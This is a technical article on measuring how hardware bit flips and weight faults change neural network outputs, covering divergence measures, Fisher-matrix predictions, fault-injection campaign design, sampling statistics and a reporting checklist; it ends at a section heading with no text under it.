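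Error size probably contributes to the near-agreement between SDC-1 and SDC-5 on ImageNet, along with the number of classes. In the floating-point networks, only flips in high-order exponent bits were likely to change the top class, and errors that large can move almost any class to the top. A small weight error is more likely to swap the top class with a close runner-up, which counts as SDC-1 but not SDC-5. The near-agreement may therefore not hold for analogue noise or low-order bit flips.

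These faults were temporary flips in the accelerator's arithmetic circuits and on-chip buffers, and the experiments excluded main memory. A flip in a buffer that holds weights is most like a weight fault, because the chip reads the wrong value several times before replacing it.

*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) uses a simpler scheme. A fault is masked if the confidences match those of the fault-free run, "safe" silent corruption if the confidences differ but the prediction stays the same, and "critical" if the prediction changes. The three-class fault and a fault that changes a confidence by a thousandth are both safe in this sense, but a divergence would distinguish them.

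### Changes in loss and perplexity

Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token. Forward KL equals the expected rise in loss only when the correct answers follow the reference model's probabilities. If they really occur with frequencies dᵢ, the fault changes the loss by

expected loss change = forward KL + Σᵢ (dᵢ − pᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The added term can be positive or negative. It matters most for small faults, because it shrinks in proportion to the logit change while KL shrinks with its square. This pattern appears in llama.cpp's figures for Llama 3, though they cover changes of number format rather than hardware faults. Converting the weights from bfloat16 to float16 raised the average loss by 0.0004 nats, sixteen times the mean KL of 0.000025. Rounding them to a simple 4-bit format raised the loss by 0.0725 nats, almost the same as the mean KL of 0.0719.

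Dutta and colleagues argue that perplexity can hide damage because gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. They note that adding symmetric noise to a model's log-probabilities leaves its perplexity unchanged. This holds only if the noisy probabilities are not rescaled to sum to one. When the noise is added to the logits, softmax does this rescaling, and the loss rises on average. If the noise in every logit averages zero, the expected rise equals the expected forward KL whatever the correct answers are. That may be why the two figures nearly agree for the 4-bit model.

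Cancellation is stronger between models that were trained separately. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) compares the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. Their perplexities of 5.68 and 5.47 correspond to a difference in loss of 0.038 nats, but the KL divergence between them is 0.197.

Perplexity is good enough for finding collapsed models. *Rotated Robustness* describes 100 trials that flipped random bits in OPT-125M's weights at a rate of three in 10,000. Perplexity stayed near its original value in most trials, exceeded 100 in five, and reached 6,442 in the worst. Some researchers also use the change in loss to rank weights by importance.

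### Matching the measure to the question

Felicio recommends counting changed decisions whenever both models can run on the task and exact agreement matters, since counting takes no more computation than a divergence. She recommends total variation for comparisons across datasets or published reports, and finds KL reliable for ranking changes to one model on one text. Her evidence comes from compression, which changes nearly every weight slightly. A single flipped bit may change no decision in a test of ordinary size, so researchers studying hardware faults have more reason to record a divergence alongside the count, and they can compute both from one pass through both models.

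| Measure | What it needs | Range | Main weakness | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Both full distributions | 0 to infinity | One vanishing probability can dominate it | How badly does the faulty model neglect the reference model's likely outputs? |
| Reverse KL | Both full distributions; for whole replies, text from the faulty model | 0 to infinity | Stays small when an output disappears | Does the faulty model produce things the reference model would avoid? |
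| Total variation | Both full distributions | 0 to 1 | Barely separates severe faults from worse ones | How much probability moved? |
| Jensen-Shannon | Both full distributions | 0 to 0.693 nats | Saturates; conventions differ | How easily could one sampled answer reveal which model produced it? |
| Hellinger distance | Both full distributions | 0 to 1 | Saturates; has no simple reading | How large is the change, on a scale proportional to small logit errors? |
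| Changed-decision rate, SDC-1 | Top answer of each model | 0 to 1 | Misses changes below the top; needs many trials | How often does the answer change? |
| SDC-5 | Reference model's top five, faulty model's top answer | 0 to 1 | Depends on the number of classes | How often is the new answer one the reference model ranked low? |
| SDC-10%, SDC-20% | Top confidence of each model | 0 to 1 | Arbitrary thresholds | Would a system that acts on confidence behave differently? |
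| Change in loss or log-perplexity | Correct answers and their probabilities | Any value, positive or negative | Gains and losses cancel | Did predictions on real data get worse? |

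## Predicting the divergence from the weight error

An engineer can often estimate a fault's divergence without running the faulty model, by following the error through the network. Simple multiplication gives the error in the faulty layer's output, and an exact formula converts the resulting shift in the logits into the divergence. Most of the uncertainty comes from how the layers in between change the error.

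### The error in the faulty layer

With xⱼ for the layer's inputs, called activations, output k of a linear layer is

yₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ Wⱼₖ

If a fault changes Wⱼₖ by δ, then yₖ changes by xⱼδ and the layer's other outputs stay the same. The error is therefore thirty times as large when xⱼ is 6 as when it is 0.2. A language model computes new activations for every token, so a fault that is harmless at one position can be severe at the next.

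This multiplication helps explain the rare collapses of OPT-125M under random bit flips. In *Rotated Robustness*, 26 of 500 trials pushed perplexity above 100. Some of these collapses were traced to single-bit faults, all in weights that multiply the same activation channel (position in the layer's input). That channel reached a magnitude of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

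An experiment that rotates the activations and weights together supports the explanation. The rotation leaves the layer's output unchanged in exact arithmetic but spreads a large activation over many channels. In a layer with 1,024 channels, a lone activation of 6 becomes about 0.19 in each. In 1,000 trials on each of four other models, between 0.1% and 3.4% of trials collapsed without the rotation and none collapsed with it. The evidence is not conclusive, because a different defence, rewiring vulnerable connections, also prevented every collapse.

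Outliers remain common in newer models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, looked for activations above 100 that were more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. They found them in 20 of 24 models. The largest activation, in one version of Gemma 3, was about 700,000. Most of the largest values occurred in the residual stream, the running total to which each block of layers adds its output. Blocks usually normalise this total before multiplying it by weights, so few weights are multiplied by values that large.

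Differences in outliers may partly explain why some models tolerate bit flips better than others, but nobody has yet shown that they do. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found Gemma-2-2B less vulnerable overall than the other models tested, and proposed this partial explanation for future work to test.

### Damping and amplification in later layers

The activation function is the first place where an error can shrink. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone, so it removes an error if the value is negative with and without the fault, and passes the error on in full if both values are positive. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1, so even an enormous error can change it by no more than 1. Bacellar and colleagues therefore favour bounded functions when exponent bits may flip.

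Normalisation can both limit an error and spread it. It subtracts the mean of a group of values and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, −1, 1 and −1 come out unchanged. If a fault raises the first to 101, the outputs become 1.73, −0.59, −0.55 and −0.59. The faulty value is no longer huge, but the other three are now almost indistinguishable. A larger error would barely change this result, unless the arithmetic overflowed.

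Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, use this to explain why some parts of a language model are more fragile than others. They injected errors into the results of matrix multiplications in two models. The most sensitive parts were the attention output projection and the last matrix of the feed-forward network, both of which feed their results towards a normalisation layer.

Huang and colleagues also found the last feed-forward matrix the most fragile part, but they attribute this to its shape. They argue that it concentrates errors because it compresses many values into fewer, whereas a matrix that expands its input dilutes them. Shape alone doesn't explain why the attention output projection is sensitive, since it usually keeps the number of values the same. Normalisation explains both cases, though shape and normalisation could act together.

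Findings also differ on whether earlier or later layers are more vulnerable to faults. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in Phi's intermediate values during a science quiz. Accuracy was 81.3% to 82.2% for faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.2% to 80.4% in the last three, where little computation remains to correct an error. Xie and colleagues found earlier layers somewhat more vulnerable. They flipped a high-order bit in results throughout a block, so their errors may have been too large for later layers to damp. Both experiments introduced errors in calculations rather than in weights.

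A simple model shows how strongly the result depends on damping. Bacellar and colleagues assume that each layer multiplies the size of an incoming error by λ, and that new faults in the layer add a mean squared error of ν. After L layers, the mean squared error is

ν (1 − λ²ᴸ) / (1 − λ²)

With ν = 1 and 30 layers, the formula gives 5.3 for λ = 0.9 and about 1,450 for λ = 1.1. When λ is 1, the errors add up to 30. Real layers don't share one value of λ, so the formula is better for understanding the effect of depth than for predicting a particular model's error.

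### The exact formula for a logit shift

Once the error has reached the logits, no further approximation is necessary. Let Δzᵢ be the change in the logit of output i, and let E denote an average weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The definition of softmax gives the faulty probabilities as

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(Δzᵢ) / E[exp Δz]

so ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) equals ln E[exp Δz] − Δzᵢ. Averaging this over the reference model's outputs gives

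forward KL = ln E[exp Δz] − E[Δz]

The formula holds for a fault of any size that leaves the logits finite. The function ln Σ exp(zᵢ) curves upwards, and its slopes at the reference logits are the reference probabilities. Geometrically, forward KL is the height of this function at the faulty logits above its tangent plane at the reference logits. *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) proves this result more generally, for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes softmax outputs.

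For small shifts, expanding the exponential and the logarithm leaves half the variance of the logit shift:

forward KL ≈ ½ Var(Δz)

The variance is also weighted by the reference probabilities. Reverse KL has the same leading term, so the two directions agree for small faults. The variance grows with the square of the shift, while the gap between the two largest logits changes in proportion to the shift, so the number of changed decisions grows roughly as the square root of KL.

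Suppose a fault shifts only the logit of a class with probability 0.7, by Δ. The exact divergence is ln(0.3 + 0.7 exp Δ) − 0.7Δ, and the quadratic approximation gives ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 × Δ², or 0.105Δ².

| Logit shift Δ | New probability of the class | Exact forward KL (nats) | Quadratic formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.721 | 0.00104 | 0.00105 |
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.0897 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 0.564 | 0.945 |
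| 10 | 0.99998 | 2.64 | 10.5 |
| −3 | 0.104 | 1.01 | 0.945 |
| −10 | 0.0001 | 5.80 | 10.5 |

For upward shifts, the quadratic formula is 1% too high at a shift of 0.1, 17% too high at 1, and gives four times the exact value at 10. It gives the same answer for upward and downward shifts, although lowering the class's logit by 10 causes more than twice the divergence of raising it by 10. For large shifts in either direction, the exact divergence grows in proportion to the shift rather than to its square.

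Adding more terms to the approximation does not fix it. At a shift of 10, including the next term changes the estimate from 10.5 to −3.5 nats, but a KL divergence cannot be negative. Sao (2026) explains this kind of failure in *Ghosts of Softmax*, a study of training steps. The infinite series for the logarithm of a softmax sum converges only for shifts up to a limit, which for two classes is √(g² + π²), where g is the gap between their logits. The example behaves like two classes because the other logits don't move, and its limit is about 3.25. A shift of 3 is just inside this limit, so convergence does not guarantee that the first term alone is accurate.

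If only the range of the logit shifts is known, Hoeffding's lemma still bounds the forward KL. When the largest and smallest shifts differ by R, forward KL is at most R²/8. A range of 0.1 therefore limits it to 0.00125 nats, however many classes there are.

### The Fisher information matrix

The quadratic formula becomes a prediction from the weights once the logit shifts are written in terms of the weight errors. Let δ be the list of all weight errors and J the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. For small errors, Δz ≈ Jδ, and substituting this into half the variance gives

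forward KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. For one input it is

F = E[∇ ln p(y) ∇ ln p(y)ᵀ] = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here y is an output sampled from the reference model, ∇ ln p(y) lists how fast the log probability of y changes with each weight, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. Predicting the average KL over many inputs requires the average of their Fisher matrices. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) sums over inputs instead, so its matrix is larger by a factor equal to the number of inputs.

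Predicting the divergence from a fault in a single weight requires only that weight's diagonal entry of F, the variance of the logits' slopes with respect to the weight. Suppose a last-layer weight multiplies an activation of 2 and affects only the logit of the class with probability 0.7. Its entry is 2² × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.84. A weight error of 0.05 then gives a predicted divergence of ½ × 0.84 × 0.05², or 0.00105 nats. This matches the table because the error shifts the logit by 2 × 0.05, or 0.1.

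F contains only first derivatives of the network, but it gives the exact curvature of KL at zero error. KL has its minimum there, so its slope with respect to the logits is zero. The chain rule multiplies the logits' second derivatives with respect to the weights by this slope, so they drop out. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives this argument for changes to an input token, and the same reasoning applies to weights.

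The Hessian of the training loss, its matrix of second derivatives, depends on the correct answers, unlike F. For softmax networks trained with cross-entropy, it equals F plus a term that multiplies the network's prediction errors by the curvature of the logits. For example, an artificial network with one weight w has two classes with logits w² and 0. If the first class has probability 0.7, F is 0.71. The second derivative of the loss is 0.11 when the first class is correct and 2.11 when the second class is correct. The average of these, weighted by the model's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.71, the same as F.

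The extra term is zero when the model fits its data perfectly. It is also zero for last-layer weights, because the logits are linear in them. Even then, the loss can have a nonzero slope where KL has none, so a tiny fault can lower the loss.

A third matrix, often called the empirical Fisher, uses the training labels instead of outputs sampled from the model. Kunstner and colleagues show that it does not generally measure curvature. Some papers call it "the Fisher", so a reader should check which labels a published sensitivity score uses before treating it as a prediction of KL. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) notes that the true Fisher also needs only first derivatives, so avoiding second derivatives is no reason to choose the empirical one.

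F is hard to store because a model with a billion weights has a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries. *OptRot* (2025), which estimates the KL caused by rounding weights, ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of F as a product of two smaller matrices. According to the paper, the result can be inaccurate. Ignoring interactions between layers adds no error when only one weight is faulty, but it can when rounding or analogue noise changes weights in every layer.

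### How far the quadratic formula holds

Felicio tested the Fisher prediction by adding independent Gaussian noise to language models' weights. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the expected divergence is ½σ² times the sum of F's diagonal entries. For measured divergences between 0.001 and 0.05 nats, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 0.986. The prediction stayed within 15% for divergences up to 0.25 nats, but beyond 2 nats the measured value was typically 1.4 times the predicted one.

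That error is an underestimate, whereas the quadratic formula was too high for the upward shifts in the table. The softmax part of the formula can err either way, and large weight errors also break the assumption that logits change in proportion to weights. No simple correction factor therefore works for severe faults.

The formula suits rounding, mild analogue noise and flips in low-order bits. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of a bfloat16 weight of 0.5 changes the weight by about 0.004, so even an activation of 6 produces an error of only 0.023 in the layer's output. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the same weight by 1.7 × 10³⁸. The quadratic formula would square that number and predict a divergence that is far too large. In practice, either normalisation and softmax would limit the divergence or the computation would overflow.

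The effect of flipping a sign bit depends on the weight's magnitude. Flipping the sign of 0.001 changes it by only 0.002, but flipping the sign of 0.5 changes it by 1, which can easily be too large for the formula, especially when the activation is large. Whether the formula applies depends on the size of the resulting logit shift, and a predicted divergence above about 0.25 nats is a good reason to run the faulty model instead.

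### Expected error under random bit flips

Before a fault happens, nobody knows which bits will flip, so a prediction has to average over the possibilities. Bacellar and colleagues assume that every stored bit flips independently with the same probability r. For one output of a layer with signed B-bit integer weights, they derive

E[(y′ − y)²] = r(1 − r) · (4ᴮ − 1)/3 · Σⱼ xⱼ² + r² [Σⱼ xⱼ(1 + 2wⱼ)]²

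Here y′ is the faulty output, and E averages over random flips. The first term is the variance. Its factor (4ᴮ − 1)/3 is the sum of the bits' squared place values, and the top bit accounts for three quarters of that sum. The second term arises because the average error in a weight is −r(1 + 2wⱼ) rather than zero. When flips are rare, the second term is usually much smaller than the first because it contains r².

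For example, if 100 weights of 8 bits each all multiply activations of 1, and each bit flips with a probability of three in 10,000, the variance of the output error is about 655 squared integer steps. The standard deviation is therefore 25.6 steps, or 0.256 if each step represents 0.01. Most of the variance comes from the few copies of these weights in which a high-order bit flips, while 79% of copies contain no flipped bit.

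The problem is much worse for floating-point weights. If the top exponent bit of a bfloat16 weight of 0.5 flips with probability one in a trillion, that bit alone contributes about 10⁶⁴ to the expected squared error. Such an average would not appear in any experiment of realistic size. Bacellar and colleagues also exclude infinite and undefined values from their calculation. For floating-point models, the probability that the error exceeds a chosen threshold is a more useful prediction than the mean.

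When the quadratic formula holds, averaging it over random faults gives

expected forward KL ≈ ½ Σⱼₖ Fⱼₖ E[δⱼδₖ]

If the errors are independent and average zero, only the diagonal entries of F contribute to the predicted divergence. Correlated faults add contributions from the off-diagonal entries, which can raise or lower it.

Suppose a failed memory line flips the top bits of all 100 integer weights together, with the same probability of three in 10,000. If none of the weights is negative, every flip subtracts 128, and the output error is −12,800 steps. The expected squared error from top bits rises from about 500 under independent flips to about 49,000. If half the weights are negative, their flips add 128 instead, and the errors cancel exactly. In both cases, the chance that at least one top bit flips falls from 3% to 0.03%.

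A fault in a quantised layer's shared zero-point has a similar effect, because it shifts every weight in the same direction. In this example, changing the zero-point by one step shifts the output by 100 steps, compared with one step for the same change to a single weight.

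## Running a fault-injection campaign and estimating the divergence

Experimenters should measure the effects of severe faults because formulas predict them poorly, and predictions for mild faults still need checking. A fault-injection campaign is a long series of these measurements. In each trial, an experimenter changes some stored weights, compares the faulty model's outputs with the reference model's, and restores the weights.

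### The procedure

1. Fix the reference model, its number format, and the software and hardware that will run it.
2. Write down the fault model: which stored numbers can go wrong, in what way and how often.
3. Choose the inputs, run the reference model on them and save its outputs.
4. Choose the number of trials and a random seed for each.
5. Insert the fault and confirm that the intended bits changed.
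6. Run the faulty model on the same inputs, then compute the divergence and count the changed decisions.
7. Restore the weights and check that the reference outputs return.
8. Repeat from step 5 with the next seed.

Bits should be flipped in the format the hardware uses to store the weights. If the weights are stored as 8-bit integers, flipping a bit in a floating-point copy simulates a different fault. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, built a tool that reads stored weights as plain bit patterns and flips the bits marked in a mask. Applying the same mask again restores the weights exactly. Subtracting analogue noise after adding it may not, because floating-point arithmetic can leave a rounding error, so the experimenter should keep a clean copy of the weights.

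Realistic error rates are often so low that most trials would contain no fault. Wen and colleagues put the typical share of wrong bits at 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for protected data-centre memory, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for on-chip memory at normal voltage, and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for hardware exposed to radiation. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits. At a rate of 10⁻¹², a copy contains 0.11 flips on average, and 89% of copies contain none. It is more efficient to put at least one flip in every trial and multiply the mean divergence by 0.11, the chance that a copy has any flips.

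When a fault is injected into a language model matters, because a real weight fault is usually present before the model reads the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested weight faults that began at different points in answering multiple-choice science questions. Phi's accuracy fell from 85.20% to 83.82% when the fault was present from the start of the prompt. Accuracy didn't change when the fault began after the first answer token, because that token had already settled the answer.

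The inputs also need checking before any faults are injected. Huang and colleagues found little measurable effect on tests in languages that their models handled poorly, since a model that is nearly guessing has little accuracy to lose. A divergence can be measured without correct answers, but it still depends on sensible text. When Felicio used greedy decoding to have instruction-tuned models continue raw encyclopedia text, almost all of the Gemma models' continuations became repetitive. The usual relation between KL and changed decisions did not hold on that text, so she discarded it. Her software now rejects any set of texts in which more than 10% are this repetitive.

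### Injection levels

Changing weights in software is quick, but it simulates only faults in the weights. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* compares this method with inserting faults while a GPU executes instructions. The experiments used three small image classifiers. The weight faults were single bit flips, while the instruction-level faults held one bit at 0 or 1, either in a register (a small store for values in use) or at the input or output of an arithmetic unit.

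Weight-level injection never caused a crash, but register-level injection did in up to 47.5% of cases. Weight faults changed the prediction in no more than 10% of cases, compared with up to 31% for instruction-level faults. The injection level also changed which protective methods looked best. For the ResNet18 classifier, the protections had a negligible effect on weight faults, but two of them increased the share of changed predictions under instruction-level faults.

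Weight-level injection is misleading for estimating how often a whole device will fail, but these results don't rule it out for studying stored weights. A faulty register can corrupt addresses and can also affect many values as the program reuses the register.

In 4,000 runs on each of six language models, Chai and colleagues found that abnormal outcomes rose from 21.7% with one flip to 85.6% with eight. This rise does not apply to weight faults, because they too injected faults at the instruction level.

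Chai and colleagues found that crashes increased much faster than silent corruption as the number of bit flips rose, and they suggest that many runs crashed before they could return a wrong answer. A divergence averaged over completed runs could therefore stay level, or even fall, as the hardware gets worse. Their software also checks that every planned flip took place. Without this check, a trial that injected nothing would look like a masked fault.

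### Sampling faults when damage is rare

Most random faults do little, so a small campaign can easily miss the ones that matter. *Rotated Robustness* reports five collapses in 100 OPT-125M trials at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11% for the true collapse rate. The full set of 500 trials, with 26 collapses, narrows the interval to 3.6%–7.5%.

Wen and colleagues averaged ten trials at each setting. Ten trials may be enough to find the error rate at which a model usually fails, but they are too few to measure rare failures at lower error rates. If the collapse rate is 5.2%, ten trials have a 59% chance of containing no collapse.

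Bits that can collapse the model on their own may be far rarer than the 5.2% collapse rate suggests. OPT-125M has roughly 85 million weights, or 680 million bits, in the layers under test, so each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. If every collapse came from a single bit, the collapse rate implies that about 180 of the 680 million bits can cause one. An experimenter flipping one random bit per trial would need nearly 4 million trials, on average, to hit one of them. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers traced only some of the collapses to single bits.

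Flipping many bits at once is a good way to search for dangerous ones. If a single bit causes a collapse, repeatedly halving a set of 200,000 flipped bits finds it in about 18 runs. The method works less well when damage requires several flips together.

If n trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rotated models in *Rotated Robustness* never collapsed in 1,000 trials each, but their true collapse rates could be as high as 0.3%. One of the models collapsed in only 0.1% of trials without protection, so its result provides almost no evidence about whether the protection works.

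Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, examine the usual formula for the number of faults to sample:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e the acceptable error in the estimated failure rate, p a guess at that rate, and t a constant set by the confidence level (2.58 for 99%). Guessing p = 0.5 gives the largest sample. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has 268,346 weights of 32 bits. Each bit can be stuck at 0 or 1, so there are 17,174,144 possible faults, and estimating the failure rate to within one percentage point requires testing 16,625 of them. Exactly half of the faults have no effect because the bit already has the stuck value. The failure rate for stuck bits is therefore half the rate for flips of the same bits.

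The formula works for estimating the effect of faults on the whole network, but not for comparing its parts. In ResNet-20, for example, only 27 of the 16,625 sampled faults would fall in the first layer. Applying the formula separately to every bit position in every layer raises the total to 4.9 million faults. Ruospo and colleagues reduced this to 207,837 by assuming a lower p for bits whose flips change the weights only slightly. They confirmed the estimates by testing all 17 million possible faults, which took about 37 days.

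A margin of error of one percentage point is also far too large when failures are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, an estimate of 0.1% ± 1% is useless. Estimating a collapse rate of 5.2% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,000 trials.

Stratified sampling can give a more precise estimate from the same number of trials. The experimenter divides the possible faults into groups, samples more heavily where outcomes vary most, and weights each group's result by its share of all faults. Suppose that flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight causes a failure 40% of the time, while flipping any other bit does so 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 2.6%. With 1,000 flips chosen at random, only about 62 hit the top exponent bit, and the standard error is 0.50 percentage points. Assigning about half of the 1,000 flips to that bit reduces the standard error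 to 0.19 points. Random sampling would need about 7,000 flips to match that. Without the weighting, the estimated failure rate would be about 20%.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, also group faults by the value of the number that the flip will corrupt. For a given layer and bit position, they allocate injections in proportion to

W √(r(1 − r))

where W is the group's share of the values and r is a risk score between 0 and 1, based on how far the flip moves the value. This cut the number of injections in their weight campaigns by an average factor of 11.2. They checked the estimates against an exhaustive campaign only for faults in the activations of one small network.

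Risk scores based on the size of the weight change can miss small changes that matter because they multiply a large activation. Every group should therefore receive a minimum number of trials, however safe it appears. If the goal is to estimate the mean divergence instead of a failure rate, the standard deviation of the divergence within each group replaces √(r(1 − r)). This standard deviation can be estimated from a small pilot campaign.

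### Uncertainty from faults and inputs

Running 20 faults on 1,000 inputs gives 20,000 divergences but only 20 independent faults. If F faults all run on the same I inputs, the squared standard error of the mean divergence is approximately

σ_F²/F + σ_I²/I + σ_FI²/(F × I)

Here σ_F measures how much the average divergence varies between faults, σ_I how much it varies between inputs, and σ_FI the variation specific to particular combinations of the two. Suppose they are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 nats. With 20 faults and 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.022 nats. Treating all 20,000 values as independent would wrongly give 0.001 nats. Using 200 faults and 100 inputs takes the same number of model runs but reduces the standard error to 0.009 nats.

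Huang and colleagues ran ten trials per input and chose a new random fault location for each trial. This covers many faults and gives a good estimate of average damage, but it cannot distinguish a fault that harms every answer from one that harms a single answer, because each fault is tested on only one input.

Bootstrapping, which here means resampling both the faults and the inputs, gives an interval without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. But no interval can account for a type of damage that never appeared in the sample. If one fault in 100 is catastrophic, a campaign of 100 trials has a 37% chance of missing all such faults, and the estimate would then have a small mean and a misleadingly narrow interval.

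The report should give the median, high percentiles and maximum alongside the mean. These statistics should describe the distribution across faults, after averaging each fault's divergence over inputs. A campaign needs 299 trials to have a 95% chance of including at least one fault beyond the 99th percentile. The maximum tends to increase with the number of trials, so it is hard to interpret without that number.

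Percentiles across tokens show whether one fault's damage is spread evenly or concentrated at a few positions. Even a change of number format can produce a long tail. In llama.cpp's comparison of bfloat16 and float16 copies of Llama 3, the largest KL divergence at any token was 0.0122 nats, almost 500 times the mean.

### Scoring the outputs

For language models, the simplest method is to score every faulty copy on the same fixed text by teacher forcing. llama.cpp can do this in two passes. The first pass runs the reference model and saves its logits. The second runs another model on the same text, loads the saved logits and reports the KL divergence and how often the two models agree on the top token. The developers use this mode for compressed models, but it could also be used for a faulty copy saved as a model file. The uncertainty it prints covers variation between tokens, not between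 faults.

Merging all tokens outside the reference model's top 64 into one group usually lowers KL very little, but in one case in 20 among Felicio's compressed and noisy models, using the full vocabulary raised it by more than 11%. Merging can lower reverse KL much more under a severe hardware fault. Suppose the reference model gives one rare token a probability of one in a million and all the tokens outside its top 64 a total of 1%. If the fault raises the rare token to 90% and nearly eliminates the others outside the top 64, that token contributes 12.3 nats to reverse KL. After merging, the whole group contributes only about 4 nats. The faulty model's top token should also be found using the full vocabulary, because a bit flip can make any token the most likely.

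Computing the output layer in 32-bit arithmetic avoids the ties that coarse bfloat16 logits cause. Felicio rescored most of her models and texts this way, because ties affected up to 6.21% of greedy decoding steps. Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards would not have removed the ties, because the logits had already been rounded. If the fault is in the output layer, the experimenter should flip the bit in the stored 16-bit weight before converting it to 32 bits.

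Estimating the divergence over whole replies requires sampled text. The simplest estimator samples replies from the reference model and averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the sampled tokens. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the three-class example, the log-ratio for one sampled answer has a mean of 0.085 nats and a standard deviation of 0.39 nats, so estimating the mean to within 10% (one standard error) requires about 2,100 samples.

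Amini and colleagues' estimator removes much of this noise by using the exact KL divergence at each position of a sampled reply, a technique called Rao-Blackwellisation. In the three-class example, this gives 0.085 immediately. For longer replies, some noise remains because different samples lead to different contexts. The method adds little computation, since both models already compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The same replies can be used to estimate forward KL for every fault, but reverse KL needs new replies from each faulty model.

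### The noise floor

Two runs of the same fault-free model can give slightly different outputs, because a change in batch size, software or processor can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Scoring the fault-free model against itself measures the divergence this causes. The second run should go through the whole procedure, including saving and reloading the outputs.

Saving the outputs can set the noise floor. llama.cpp stores logits as 16-bit integers to save space, and on Llama 3 this alone produced a mean KL of 0.00055 nats between the float16 model and its own saved outputs. The 8-bit version scored 0.00136 in the same test. If the storage errors are small and unrelated to the compression errors, the two contributions roughly add, which leaves about 0.0008 for compression. The divergence from a single low-order bit flip could easily fall below the storage noise floor,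 so measuring it would require more precise storage.

Changed decisions have a noise floor too. Felicio ran the same original model with two GPU programs, and the top token differed at about two of 1,024 positions (0.20%). In a similar comparison, a fault that changes 0.2% of decisions would be indistinguishable from a change of software.

### Non-finite outputs

An undefined value usually spreads, since almost any arithmetic on it gives another undefined value. Every scoring program should check for infinite and undefined logits before selecting the top token. Otherwise, some software will return a token anyway, and the trial will look like an ordinary wrong answer.

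The mean KL covers only the trials with finite outputs, so the numbers of non-finite trials and crashes should be reported separately beside it. The mean total variation over all trials can still be bounded, because total variation cannot exceed 1. If 3% of trials are non-finite and the others have a mean total variation of 0.02, the overall mean is at most 0.0494.

### Faults during training

A fault during training can affect every later update to the weights, so measuring its effect only immediately afterwards is not enough. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected bit flips into two small language models during training and recorded both the largest rise in loss and the rise that remained at the end. Faults in the values passed between layers often caused a sharp rise that faded. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly each token draws on others, caused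 only a modest immediate change but the largest final one.

Xia and colleagues divided each rise by the largest difference they saw between repeated fault-free runs. For one model, that difference was 0.0093 nats at any single step but only 0.0005 at the end of training. A rise of 0.002 nats would therefore clearly exceed this variation at the end of training but not during it. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time on 1% of training steps, far more than a typical hardware fault would affect, so the results indicate which parts are sensitive but not how often training will fail.

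In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) paired each faulty run with a fault-free run that used the same random seed and data order, so that without the fault both would end with identical weights. Faults in every type of matrix multiplication they tested made the weights drift, often while the loss looked normal. This drift alone does not prove harm, because fault-free runs with different seeds also end with different weights. They compared the faulty runs' loss with that of fault-free runs on ten seeds, which was 4.30 ± 0.006. Flips in the highest exponent bits often produced undefined values.

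Neither study changed stored weights, and both measured loss instead of KL. Later updates might correct a corrupted weight or build on it, so the studies' findings may not apply to weight faults. To test this, an experimenter could measure the divergence from the fault-free twin soon after the fault and again at the end of training, then compare both values with the divergence between two fault-free runs.

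### Reporting checklist

- The reference model, its number format, and the software and hardware that ran it.
- The injection level, the numbers open to corruption, the type of fault, and either the bit error rate or the number of flips per trial.
- When each fault began and how long it lasted.
- The inputs, and whether the text was fixed, greedy or sampled.
- The number of faults, the number of inputs, how the experimenter paired them, and the random seeds.
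- Any stratification, with the weight given to each group.
- The direction and units of the divergence, and whether it is per token or per reply.
- The number of tokens kept, the treatment of the rest, and the precision of the output layer and saved logits.
- The mean, median, 99th percentile and maximum across faults, with an interval that covers both faults and inputs.
- The changed-decision rate, and the treatment of ties.
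- The counts of crashes, non-finite outputs and trials in which the injection failed.
- The noise floor from rerunning the reference model.
- For faults during training, the deviation soon after the fault and at the end.

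## Translating a divergence into changed answers and lost accuracy

An engineer who has measured a divergence usually wants to know how many answers the fault changed, and how many of those changes did harm. Most of the evidence comes from deliberately compressed language models, so it needs checking before anyone applies it to hardware faults.

### Stable accuracy, changing answers

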